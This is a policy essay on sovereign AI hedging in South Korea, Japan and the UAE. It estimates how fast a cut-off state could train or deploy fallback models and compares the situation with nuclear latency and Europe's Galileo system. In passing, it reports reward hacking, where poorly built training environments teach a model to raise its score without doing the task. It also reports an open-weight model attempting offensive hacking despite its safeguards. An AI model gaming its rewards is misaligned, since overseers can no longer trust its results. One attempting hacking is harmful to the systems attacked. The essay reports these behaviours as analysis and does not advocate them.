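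Noetra's budget looks tight. South Korea has budgeted about 390 million won, or $290,000, for each Vera Rubin chip, presumably including servers and networking. At that price, Noetra's chips would cost about $8 billion, more than the whole subsidy. Either the 44 shareholders will pay a good deal themselves, or the two governments' figures cover different things.

For now, Japan has a smaller base. A national research institute runs ABCI 3.0, a public AI supercomputer with about 6,000 Nvidia H200 chips, and SoftBank has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. NTT and the start-up Preferred Networks have trained Japanese-language models from scratch. These models are far from the frontier, but training them has given Japan people who have built a model from start to finish.

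Japanese officials argue that continued reliance on foreign AI would weaken Japan's competitiveness and economy, and that economic security makes the matter urgent, according to 吳 (2026), in *日本斥資兆元啟動國產AI計畫 聚焦製造業優勢突圍美中競爭*. Analysts sometimes view programmes like Noetra a little differently, as a fallback in case American AI becomes unavailable. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, talks of giving the world a "third option" besides American and Chinese systems. The government's headline goal is 10 million AI-equipped robots by 2040, as CNA reports in *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026).

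This programme is mainly industrial. Noetra's advantage is supposed to be data that Japanese factories keep private, such as records of heat, vibration and wear. A model trained to predict when a machine tool will fail cannot replace one that writes software or searches it for flaws.

The Sakai data centre is more flexible than the model, because in an emergency Japan could use its chips to run any open-weight model it had downloaded, provided that somebody had already prepared the software and decided which users would get priority. Japan would then have AI latency much as it has nuclear latency, as a by-product of industrial policy.

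An American export ban in 2027 could leave the Sakai data centre half empty, whereas the main effect of a ban in 2029 would be to stop Japan from expanding it. The United States kept a right of consent over what Japan did with American reactor fuel, but under its current rules it has much less say over chips that a Japanese company has bought for its own use. Those rules changed in November and could change again.

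Japan is also trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips. It has put large sums into Rapidus, a company that aims to mass-produce advanced chips in Hokkaido from 2027, using technology developed with IBM. Even if Rapidus succeeds, it will manufacture chips that others design. Noetra's order suggests the government expects to need Nvidia's chips for now.

### The UAE: a host for American data centres

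The UAE is small and rich, with plenty of energy. The UAE and Japan together account for nearly two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment that governments have disclosed, according to CNAS, although that total includes both announced plans and money spent. The UAE wants income from AI as oil becomes less important, and Abu Dhabi, its largest emirate, wants to have the world's first fully "AI-native" government by 2027.

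In 2023 the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon 180B, then one of the best open-weight models in the world. The institute trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud, so the project needed an American company's consent. Most of the institute's later Falcon models have been much smaller.

The K2 models come from Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, and are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The university and the Emirati company G42 launched K2 Think in September 2025. They built it by further training one of Alibaba's Qwen models, so it would have failed South Korea's from-scratch rule. A few months later the university released K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch, and built a new version of K2 Think on it.

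The UAE therefore has people who know how to make a model, but many are foreigners, and the university also runs laboratories in Silicon Valley and Paris. In a serious dispute with Washington, some staff might leave or find that American law limited their work.

The UAE's computing projects are on a much larger scale than its models. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the US and the UAE announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw 5 gigawatts, nearly the full output of the four reactors at Barakah, the country's only nuclear power station. G42 is building the campus. Its first large tenant is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt project that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. The first 200 megawatts are planned for 2026.

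American companies will use most of the campus. When the deal was announced, Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said American companies would operate the data centres. Reuters reported at the time that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American firms.

G42's own licences have been smaller and slower to arrive. Microsoft received permission in September 2025 to ship more advanced chips to its data centres in the UAE. In November, the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on strict security and reporting conditions. At about 2 kilowatts per chip with cooling, these would draw 70 megawatts, or 1.4 per cent of the planned campus's power capacity.

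Oracle, an American company, runs Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud for the government on infrastructure linked to G42. CNAS lists the cloud as having more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Keeping sensitive data inside the emirate protects it from some foreign access, but gives little protection against a US government order to Oracle. The CNAS index puts the budget at $3.54 billion, which is far too much for 4,000 chips. Abu Dhabi has allotted the same sum, 13 billion dirhams, to its whole government digital strategy, so the entry probably overstates the cloud's cost.

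### Conditions, Chinese ties and drones

Washington's main worry about the UAE was that chips or know-how would leak to China, because G42 had used Huawei equipment and held shares in Chinese technology companies. By early 2024 G42 had promised to remove the Chinese hardware, and its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. In the 2025 deal the UAE also promised to bring its security rules closer to America's and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

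These conditions are much easier to enforce on hardware and ownership than on software. CNAS found Qwen in use in Emirati projects in 2026, after G42 had given up its Chinese suppliers. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Qwen without the Chinese developer's permission, and an American inspector counting chips would not detect the download.

The UAE made a similar choice about nuclear technology. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, it renounced enrichment and reprocessing in return for American cooperation on a large civilian power programme. It bought Barakah's reactors from South Korea and imports their fuel. With both AI and nuclear power, it accepted a supplier's terms to get large facilities quickly, and gave up some self-sufficiency.

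This may be a reasonable bet. An American order to close the campus would cost OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft a great deal, and they would lobby against it. The buildings and chips are also on UAE territory, so in an extreme case the UAE could seize them. But it would then have to take control of systems whose operators hold the passwords and keys, and it could hardly expect another shipment of chips.

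The campus is also at risk from regional conflict. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE, and another strike landed close enough to a third, in Bahrain, to damage it. Amazon advised its customers in the region to move their work elsewhere. Customers that had chosen a local data centre to keep their data under local control would lose that control by following this advice.

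A planned cut-off leaves the chips intact, but a missile can destroy them along with their power and cooling systems. Concentrating many gigawatts of data centres in one place makes them cheaper to run but also easier to hit. South Korean data centres are also within range of North Korean missiles, and Japan's Sakai site is exposed to earthquakes, but the UAE is the only one of the three countries where an enemy has already attacked commercial data centres.

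### Latent capability or hosting

| | South Korea | Japan | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | About 21,000 B200-equivalents in state hands; 260,000 Nvidia chips promised to the country | About 6,000 H200s in the main public AI supercomputer; 27,500 Rubins due by 2028 | 5-gigawatt campus planned; more than 4,000 Blackwells in Abu Dhabi's government cloud |
| Models | Several large ones trained from scratch | Smaller ones; Noetra's first due by March 2027 | Falcon and K2 |
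| Who owns and runs it | South Korean companies and the state | Japanese companies, with state money | G42 owns much of the infrastructure; American companies run most of the computing |
| What Washington could switch off | Little of the domestic system | Little of the domestic system | Most services on the campus and the government cloud |
| What Washington could refuse | New chips | New chips, including most of Noetra's | New chips, even for ordinary purchases |
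| Stated purpose | Less dependence, a top-three place in AI, cyber defence | Competitive industry, robots, less dependence | AI-run government, income beyond oil |
| Judgement | Latent | Partly latent, more so after 2028 | Mostly a host |

South Korea has the strongest claim to AI latency. If it lost access to American models tomorrow, it could move a good deal of ordinary office work to models that its own companies have trained and already run. But those models are weaker at demanding work such as cyber defence, and the government has not published a plan for taking over company-owned chips in an emergency.

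Japan could do some of the same today, but it has less public compute and its models are less proven. Noetra will improve Japan's position considerably if the chips arrive. The government could get more insurance for the same money by requiring Sakai to keep a tested general-purpose model ready to run.

The UAE will probably have far more computing power on its soil than South Korea or Japan, but it could count on less of it. Its latent capability is small and consists of the Falcon and K2 teams and whatever chips G42 operates itself. For the rest of the computing power, its position resembles that of Germany, which hosts American nuclear bombs at an air base but cannot use them without the American president's permission.

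## How fast could a latent AI state catch up?

A state that loses access to American models could switch to an open-weight model within days if it has already installed and tested one. Training a new model close to the frontier would probably take a year or more, even with 100,000 chips and an experienced team. Japan would plausibly need about as long to build one crude nuclear device. The new model would already be behind the frontier by the time it was finished, while even a crude device would serve its builders' purpose.

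### The length of one training run

In 2025 Iran was less than a week from having the uranium for a bomb because it had already done nearly all of the enrichment work. The equivalent calculation for AI starts with the arithmetic needed to train a model:

training time = total operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak achieved)

The share of peak allows for the time chips spend waiting for data and for one another, and 40 per cent is a reasonable figure for a well-run cluster. One Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at most. If a model needs 10^26 operations and a state has 10,000 of these chips, the run takes:

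10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 289 days

With 100,000 chips it takes 29 days. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster that size costs $3–5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power.

This assumes that the state trains models as efficiently as the leading companies do. Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, and companies keep many of their methods secret. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the methods improve. They used scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests) to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then modelled a model's capability *C* as:

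*C* = *k* × log(*F*) + *b*

Here *F* is the number of training operations, *k* is how much extra operations help, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year and *k* averaged 0.168. The operations needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six. A state whose methods are 12 months behind needs six times as many operations to match the 10^26 model, which would take it about 174 days instead of 29.

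The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues could estimate *k* only from three generations of Meta's Llama models, which gave yearly gains ranging from nothing to fiftyfold. At fiftyfold, the 29 days would become almost four years. Other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives twofold to sixfold, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses threefold.

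| Yearly gain in efficiency | 100,000 chips, methods one year behind | 100,000 chips, methods two years behind | 10,000 chips, methods one year behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 58 days | 116 days | 579 days |
| Threefold | 87 days | 260 days | 868 days |
| Sixfold | 174 days | 1,042 days | 1,736 days |

Ho and colleagues also assume that better methods help equally at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many of them help little, or even do harm, in small runs and are useful only in large ones. A hedger with few chips would lose less by lacking such methods, because it could not use them to full effect. It would also find them harder to discover, because they might appear not to work in small experiments.

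### Chips or know-how?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. He considered 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5, which would turn the 174 days into about 17 months.

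The better-equipped hedgers already have enough chips for one training run of 10^26 operations. South Korea's government could complete such a run in about two months with the chips it holds, and Europe's JUPITER supercomputer would need about four. Neither South Korea nor Europe has produced a model as good as the best Claude models. Some of South Korea's chips arrived only recently and several teams share them, so a lack of chips explains part of the gap, but know-how probably explains more. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their data. If Anthropic is right, even American companies with plenty of chips have not managed to copy its methods quickly.

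This reverses the usual nuclear problem, in which the material is harder to get than the design. An AI hedger can buy its material if the supplier state allows it, but nobody sells the full recipe for a frontier model.

Chips still matter a great deal because companies use them to develop the know-how. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations. But Kaplan also says compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data (training text that models write) and later training stages all use it.

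A single training run can be a small part of an AI developer's spending. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $210 million at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so the run would cost about 2 per cent of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest pays for serving customers rather than research, but a state that budgets only for the final run will still leave out most of the cost of staying near the frontier.

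### What the formula leaves out

Before a large training run, researchers test many ideas on smaller ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, a state with as many researchers as a leading company but a tenth of its research compute would progress at about 35 per cent of the company's pace. With a tenth of both, it would progress at 10 per cent. A follower can go faster than this by copying published methods, but it still has to test which of them work together.

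The state also needs data. At six operations per active parameter per token, a run of 10^26 operations on a model with 400 billion active parameters would use about 42 trillion tokens, roughly four times as many as SK Telecom used for A.X K1. A government could give its developers access to public archives and broadcasts, but they would still have to clean the material and remove duplicates before the run.

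Training after pretraining can change a model's abilities a great deal. A model learns to predict text in pretraining, and developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems and completing tasks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index that Anthropic calculates, although their results at the end of pretraining were almost the same. The effect was bigger for OpenAI's models. According to 机器之心, GPT-4o scored 127 on the index and o3 scored 149, although their pretraining results were nearly equal.

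Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are scored practice tasks. A hedging state would have to build its own, and a badly designed one can teach a model to raise its score without doing the task properly. If the state started building environments only after a cut-off, this work could easily delay it more than the pretraining run would.

Catching up takes experienced people. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model, and they add that money alone does not buy the leading laboratories' accumulated know-how. A latent state therefore needs a team that has recently taken a large model through every stage of development. A list of qualified people to call up would be much less useful.

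Finally, the country has to go on using AI while the new model is in training. Suppose that 20 million people each use 50,000 tokens a day, or a trillion tokens in total, and that the fallback is Moonshot's Kimi K3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At one byte per parameter, one copy would fill the memory of at least 35 H100s. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, so 10 per cent of peak is a safer assumption here:

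(10^12 × 2 × 1.04 × 10^11) ÷ (86,400 × 10^15 × 0.1) ≈ 24,000 chips

If demand at busy hours is twice the average, the country needs about 48,000 chips. A state with 100,000 chips would have only about half left for training, and the 174 days would become roughly 11 months. The state might not be able to rent the difference abroad. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

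The state could also pause training or ration use, but it would lose more time if it had not agreed on priorities in advance. The table gives rough times for states with different starting positions. The last two rows include time for experiments and later training as well as the run itself.

| What the state has when access ends | What it still has to do | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| A tested open-weight model already running | Move users across | Days |
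| Downloaded weights and enough chips | Build and test a service | Weeks |
| 100,000 chips and an experienced team, a year behind | Train a near-frontier model | 12 to 18 months |
| 10,000 chips and an experienced team, a year behind | Train a near-frontier model | Two years or more |

### How far behind the open-weight models are

A hedger that relies on an open-weight model can skip most of this work, but it has to accept the model's weaknesses. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured Kimi K3's hacking skills in July. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target machine, while the best American models achieved it in 20 cases on average.

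The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to step 28.5. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier, got to step 11.

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company. In July, Kimi K3 got just over halfway through another simulated attack. If the two simulations are similarly difficult, Kimi K3 was roughly four to six months behind the best public models on this kind of task. It may be further behind at writing the most serious exploits, since it did not manage any.

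The assessment was preliminary and covered only hacking, so it does not show how far Kimi K3 lags in translation or office work. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. A hospital or power company comparing Kimi K3 with the public version of an American model might find a smaller gap.

The security firm Irregular later tested Kimi K3 on its own machines, as a hedger would run it. The model did well on self-contained problems and was particularly good at adapting published attack techniques to new settings. Together with the V8 results, this suggests that Kimi K3 is closer to the frontier when it can build on known methods than when it has to find new ones.

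American companies have also released stronger models since July. Anthropic's best public model scored 169.9 on the company's index in June, when it released Fable 5, and 179.4 by November, with Fable 5.2. Newer open-weight models such as Mistral Large 4 may have kept pace, but we can't tell from the July assessment.

### The frontier keeps moving

A fission bomb of 1945 design would still destroy a city. An armed state has to keep its missiles ahead of its enemies' defences, but the technical requirements for a first bomb don't change, so a threshold state that pauses for five years is no further from building one.

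The AI frontier keeps advancing while a hedging state tries to catch up. With 100,000 chips and methods a year behind, a state that starts training today would finish in about six months with a model as good as today's frontier. It would then be six months behind rather than a year. To keep that gap from growing, it would have to start the next run at once and improve its methods as fast as the leaders improve theirs. If its methods stopped improving at the cut-off, matching the frontier as it stands a year later would take nearly three years of training at the sixfold rate.

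A latent state would also have further to go than a comparison with public models shows. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had an unreleased model in November that scored 186.3 on the company's own index, 16 points above Fable 5. That gain came within about five months and was bigger than the gain from the first to the last of the three Sonnet models. Because the index is Anthropic's own, it is better for comparing Claude models with one another than for ranking companies.

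Until recently, followers also had to keep up as training runs grew much larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the size of a run now matters less than it did. This helps a state with a fixed number of chips, but it also means that buying more chips does less to make up for poor methods.

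### Chips age, plutonium keeps

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a stock loses less than 0.1 per cent of its plutonium-239 in three decades. Old plutonium is harder to handle, but Japan does not have to replace its stock every few years to remain a threshold state.

A chip reserve loses value quickly even if every chip still works. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 1.3 times a year. After five years, new chips would do 3.7 times as much for the same money. To maintain the value of a $4 billion cluster at that rate of improvement, a state would have to spend roughly $900 million a year replacing about 23 per cent of it. That cost strengthens the case for using the chips for ordinary work and taking them over only in an emergency.

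Old chips can do more as training methods improve. If efficiency improves threefold a year, after two years the same cluster can train the same model in a ninth of the time. But the state benefits only if its engineers know the new methods, so they need regular practice. Stored plutonium needs guards and inspectors, but it doesn't become less useful if its keepers fall behind on research.

### Learning from models that may disappear

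Many developers rely partly on distillation, which lets a model learn from a stronger one with much less compute than the stronger one needed. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for that reason. A hedger that distils an American model can look much closer to independence than it is, because it has not shown that it could make the same progress alone.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits. This is plausible because American developers block many requests for exploits, so a model trained on their models' outputs would see few good examples. A fallback model built by distillation might therefore be weakest at the tasks the supplier most wants to control.

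A cut-off would also take away the engineers' best tools, as Leicht warned, and the loss could be large. Tadepalli reports an estimate by the testing organisation METR that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research, but thinks the true share is below half because Anthropic probably bought more research compute at the same time. Even a much smaller share would matter to a hedging state trying to catch up quickly.

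Nuclear hedgers also learned from foreign suppliers, as Japan did when it used a French design for its Tokai plant. But once Japan's engineers had mastered the plant, they could keep running it, and Japan's plutonium would not have become less useful if France had stopped sharing designs. An AI hedger has to keep learning from abroad because frontier models keep improving.

A state can reduce this dependence by learning from open-weight models, but developers may not keep releasing them. In July 2026, reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models led a group writing for 179 technology founders and companies to object, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others published a joint statement in favour of open models. If the United States restricted Chinese models and pressed its allies to follow, its decisions could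 cut those allies off from both American models and new Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep lawfully obtained weights, and the machines to run them, instead of assuming that they can download a model when they need it.

### When last year's model is enough

For many uses, the moving frontier does not matter much. A clinic that needs accurate summaries of patient records does not need a model that can find new flaws in a browser. A model that can do the job today will still be able to do it next year, even if the best American model is far ahead by then.

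Any fixed level of capability also becomes about four times cheaper each year, given the threefold yearly gain in methods and the 1.3-fold gain in hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than ten million in 2026, and conclude that a determined state "can always build last year's model".

A state that only wants to reach a fixed level of capability can sometimes get there sooner by delaying training. With 10,000 chips and methods a year behind, it would need 1,736 days of training to match today's 10^26 model. If its methods improve sixfold a year, it could wait about 14 months, train for about seven, and finish in 21 months. In the meantime, it could run an open-weight model. Waiting works only if the state can still learn new methods during the cut-off, from published research or its own experiments.

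Even some cyber defence does not need the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski give the examples of sorting through logs, deciding which software to repair first and reviewing code. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for software flaws, found a critical one in SQLite, a widely used database program, and developers were able to fix it before attackers exploited it. Frontier models have improved a great deal since then, but finding such a flaw is still just as useful. The National Cyber Security Centre observed in March 2026 that attacks run by AI tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, so a defender could often notice them with modest tools.

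The argument is weaker where a rival is also improving. A power company's defenders may be able to stop last year's attacks but miss a flaw that an attacker's newer model can find. A software firm that takes twice as long as its foreign competitors to write a program will lose customers, even if its own model is as good as ever. Armed forces have the same problem, and access to frontier models may matter most to them.

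The capability a fallback model needs can also change. A hospital that uses AI only to draft letters could fall back on a fairly simple model. If it later hands appointments, test orders and billing to agents that work for hours without supervision, it will need a fallback that can do the same. Governments would therefore have to retest their fallbacks against the work people currently do with AI and replace any that fall short, even if they perform as well as when they were installed.

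## Does hedging steady the tiered order or wear it down?

Hedging could steady the tiered access order by making dependence on American AI more tolerable, or wear it down by giving countries a way out of that dependence. One hospital's fallback model will have little effect either way, but a group of allies with near-frontier models could have a large effect in both directions. Europe has hedged against American technology before, with the satellite navigation system Galileo. Washington tried to prevent it, failed, and then negotiated terms that have held for more than twenty years.

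### What a steady order would look like

"Steady" has to mean something observable, or each side can claim any event as support. In a steady order, the supplier state would rarely cut customers off, and hedgers would comply with the conditions attached to the chips they buy. Nobody would rush to build a rival frontier model, and the supplier would not coerce countries because they hedge.

| What to watch | Record up to December 2026 |
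|---|---|
| Cut-offs | One in June 2026, which Washington lifted after 18 days; early access is still uneven |
| Export conditions | G42 gave up its Chinese hardware; Washington still fears that buyers in several countries will pass chips on to China |
| Rival frontier models | South Korea has budgeted for a model near the best Chinese ones; nobody has funded Leicht's $500 billion project |
| Coercion of hedgers | No known case against an ally; a draft American letter warns against "duplicative initiatives" |

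Less visible cut-offs may already be getting more common. *Locked in*, a November 2026 paper from the British think tank IPPR, says the United States asked AI companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. If so, the institute's missed test of Mythos 5.1 was probably not Anthropic's choice alone.

An order can be steady but unfair. If middle powers had no alternative, they might complain less in public and accept worse terms.

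### Why insurance might steady it

A government with a fallback can depend on American models more safely, because its hospitals and ministries could keep running without them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) takes roughly this view. It advises Europe, Japan and South Korea to keep buying American systems while building enough capacity of their own to keep dependence from becoming subordination. They would also stay in Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains with 24 signatories.

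Countries without a hedge might try something more drastic. Leicht warns in *The Awareness Gap* that advanced economies that are slow to notice AI progress may not play the part that a world run by two AI powers assigns them. Under a plan published by Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, US allies would be ready to sell their chips and chipmaking machines to China instead if Washington refused them frontier AI, and might later demand kill switches on American data centres. A hedge of a few thousand chips and a tested open-weight model is mild by comparison.

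But a fallback eases only the fear of losing the work it can do, such as writing letters and summaries. A defence ministry that expects the best models to decide wars will fear dependence as much as before.

A fallback might also discourage cut-offs. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop held five days into the June cut-off, predicts that sovereignty will increasingly serve as a deterrent. The deterrents it describes are mostly forms of leverage, such as scarce minerals, cheap energy or a market too big to lose. The memo also notes that a country may be able to use its leverage only once, because AI companies will then find other suppliers and customers. A fallback is more durable because it reduces the harm from a cut-off without threatening anyone.

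Whether a fallback deters a cutoff depends on the supplier's motive. If Washington wants a concession, a fallback weakens the pressure. In June 2026, Washington made no demands on allies and wanted to keep a hacking capability from spreading. A fallback doesn't make a cutoff less useful for that purpose, and it could make the decision easier because officials would know that their allies could cope.

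Suppose officials score the security gain from a cut-off at 10, the harm to allies at 8 and the lost business for American companies at 4. The combined harm is 12, so they leave access alone. If fallbacks halve the harm to allies, the total drops to 8 and officials go ahead with the cut-off. But customers with a working fallback may never come back. If that raises the lost business to 7, the total is 11 and officials hold back again. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a fallback deters this kind of cut-off mainly by threatening American sales.

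In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for having many suppliers. They argue that policies meant to keep powerful AI in few hands create single points of failure. If most applications run on one model, a flaw in that model affects all of them. The June order fits their argument well, since one letter to one company disabled two models worldwide.

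Having more suppliers helps less if they all depend on the same thing. SK Telecom, Mistral and Noetra all rely on Nvidia chips, and models distilled from the same American system may share its blind spots. A country that runs three models on one company's hardware can switch models if one fails, but a ban on chips would threaten all three.

### Why it might wear the order down

Export controls are less effective when buyers can get something similar elsewhere. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, describes a "rubber band" pattern in which open models keep catching up with the frontier. It concludes that most states can have good enough AI without building frontier models. Hedgers that publish their own models would strengthen this pattern.

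In a June interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, Leicht explains why Washington would object if allies released open models about four months behind the frontier. American defenders would know that any dangerous capability they discovered would soon reach terrorists and hostile states, and American companies would have only those four months to sell a new capability exclusively.

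Anthropic gives the main reply from the supplier's side in an essay on what AI leadership might look like in 2028. It argues that chip controls on China have been very successful, and that Chinese laboratories stay close only through talent, loopholes and copying from American models. Anthropic is not neutral, since it benefits from limits on its competitors, but its argument implies that chip controls can keep working after controls on models have lost much of their effect.

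Hedgers have also contributed little to the spread so far. The most capable open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and a hospital that downloads one does not make it more available to others. Mistral and Motif do add to the supply by publishing strong models of their own.

A second worry is that one country's hedge prompts another's. In the nuclear case, Waltz feared a rush to rearm in a crisis. AI hedgers have less reason to fear one another, since South Korea loses nothing if Japan installs a tested open-weight model. But they compete for chips, and a rumour of an export ban could set off panic buying. The supplier's own conduct probably prompts more hedging than other countries' hedges do. CNAS's count of sovereign AI projects rose by about a third between April and August 2026, a period that includes the June cut-off, although some of the increase may come from better counting.

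Suppliers may also come to trust hedgers less. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that a great power that expects AI to decide military contests will try to keep its best systems from spreading to third parties. A customer that trains its own models is an obvious place for know-how to leak. But American companies sell the hedgers much of what they need, and would lose money if Washington started treating their customers as a threat.

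The safety objection is harder to answer. Forethought accepts that empowering middle powers could intensify racing and make it harder to prevent harm from technologies that favour attackers, such as bioweapons. The risk that at least one developer breaches a safety limit grows with the number of developers. If each independently had a 95 per cent chance of keeping to the limit in a given year, the chance that all would comply would be 77 per cent with five developers and 60 per cent with ten. Open weights make this worse because nobody can withdraw them. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking operations.

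The calculation should include only developers that can reach the dangerous capability, such as a new allied frontier laboratory, and not a ministry using last year's model for translation. Forethought's case for accepting the risk is that middle powers with some influence could press the United States and China to slow down. Middle powers could also supply expertise, as Britain's AI Security Institute already does, but a country doesn't need to train a frontier model for that.

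### Galileo: a hedge against an ally

The US military developed the Global Positioning System (GPS) and still runs it. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. In the late 1990s the EU decided to build its own civilian system, Galileo. Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, finds that the fundamental reason was political and included some distrust of the United States. French President Jacques Chirac said that without Galileo, Europe would become an American "vassal", the word Caffarra now uses about AI.

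Lewis thinks there was no chance of the United States switching off GPS for Europe. Americans therefore suspected that the stated motive was a cover for seeking commercial advantage or some control over US military activity. European officials who wanted insurance against an unlikely event looked dishonest to their American allies. A government that hedges against American AI can justify doing so more easily, because Washington has already cut off access once.

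The hedge began to bring benefits before any of its satellites had flown. In 1996 President Bill Clinton promised to stop degrading the civilian GPS signal by 2006. He stopped in May 2000, partly because commercial users were pressing for it and partly because officials feared that degrading the signal was encouraging other countries to build their own systems.

The most serious American objection was that Galileo's encrypted signal for governments would overlap with a new American military signal. In a war, the United States could not have jammed an enemy's use of Galileo without also jamming its own forces. Americans also worried that the EU would make Galileo compulsory for uses such as air traffic, and that China, a partner in the project, would learn from it or use the encrypted signal. Some thought Europe should spend the money on its armed forces instead.

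In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy secretary of defense, wrote to fifteen European defence ministers and asked them to pass on his concerns about Galileo, the EU's planned satellite navigation system, before a meeting of transport ministers. Space Daily's *US Warns EU Above Galileos Possible Military Conflicts* reports that the transport ministers then failed to agree on the project, and that Loyola de Palacio, the EU's transport commissioner, complained openly of American pressure. The European Commission responded that the letter gave the impression that Washington mainly wanted to protect its world monopoly on secure navigation, according to the text reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo*.

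A project spokesman said in January 2002 that Galileo was "almost dead", but two months later European governments agreed to fund it. Lewis suggests the Wolfowitz letter may have backfired, as such appeals often do when they look heavy-handed. American diplomats also lobbied governments individually. A cable published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, records a delegation's visit to Rome to discuss the overlapping signals.

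Washington first argued that a modernised GPS would make Galileo unnecessary, and then that Galileo should be a subordinate part of GPS. By 2003 it had accepted that it could not stop the Europeans, and it concentrated on making the two systems compatible.

The United States and Europe signed an agreement on 26 June 2004. Europe moved its signals away from the American military one, so that either side could jam the other's system without harming its own. The United States accepted Galileo as an independent system and agreed to use the European design for a common civilian signal. Each side also promised not to discriminate in trade, and to consult the other before effectively requiring anyone to use a particular system (Commerce Department, *GPS-Galileo Agreement*). The agreement formally entered into force only in December 2011, according to the United Nations' *Agreement on the promotion,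 provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (2004).

Commentators disagreed about who had won. Lewis called it a negotiation among equals, while The Space Review's *What's the frequency, Jacques?* described an "almost total victory" for the Bush administration. The Europeans gave way on the frequency issue the Pentagon cared about most, but they kept their independent system, which was the point of the hedge. Their worry was also less far-fetched than it had seemed. *US to Shut Down GPS in Crisis* (2004) reports that a policy President George W. Bush signed that December led to orders to plan for shutting off civilian GPS signals in certain emergencies.

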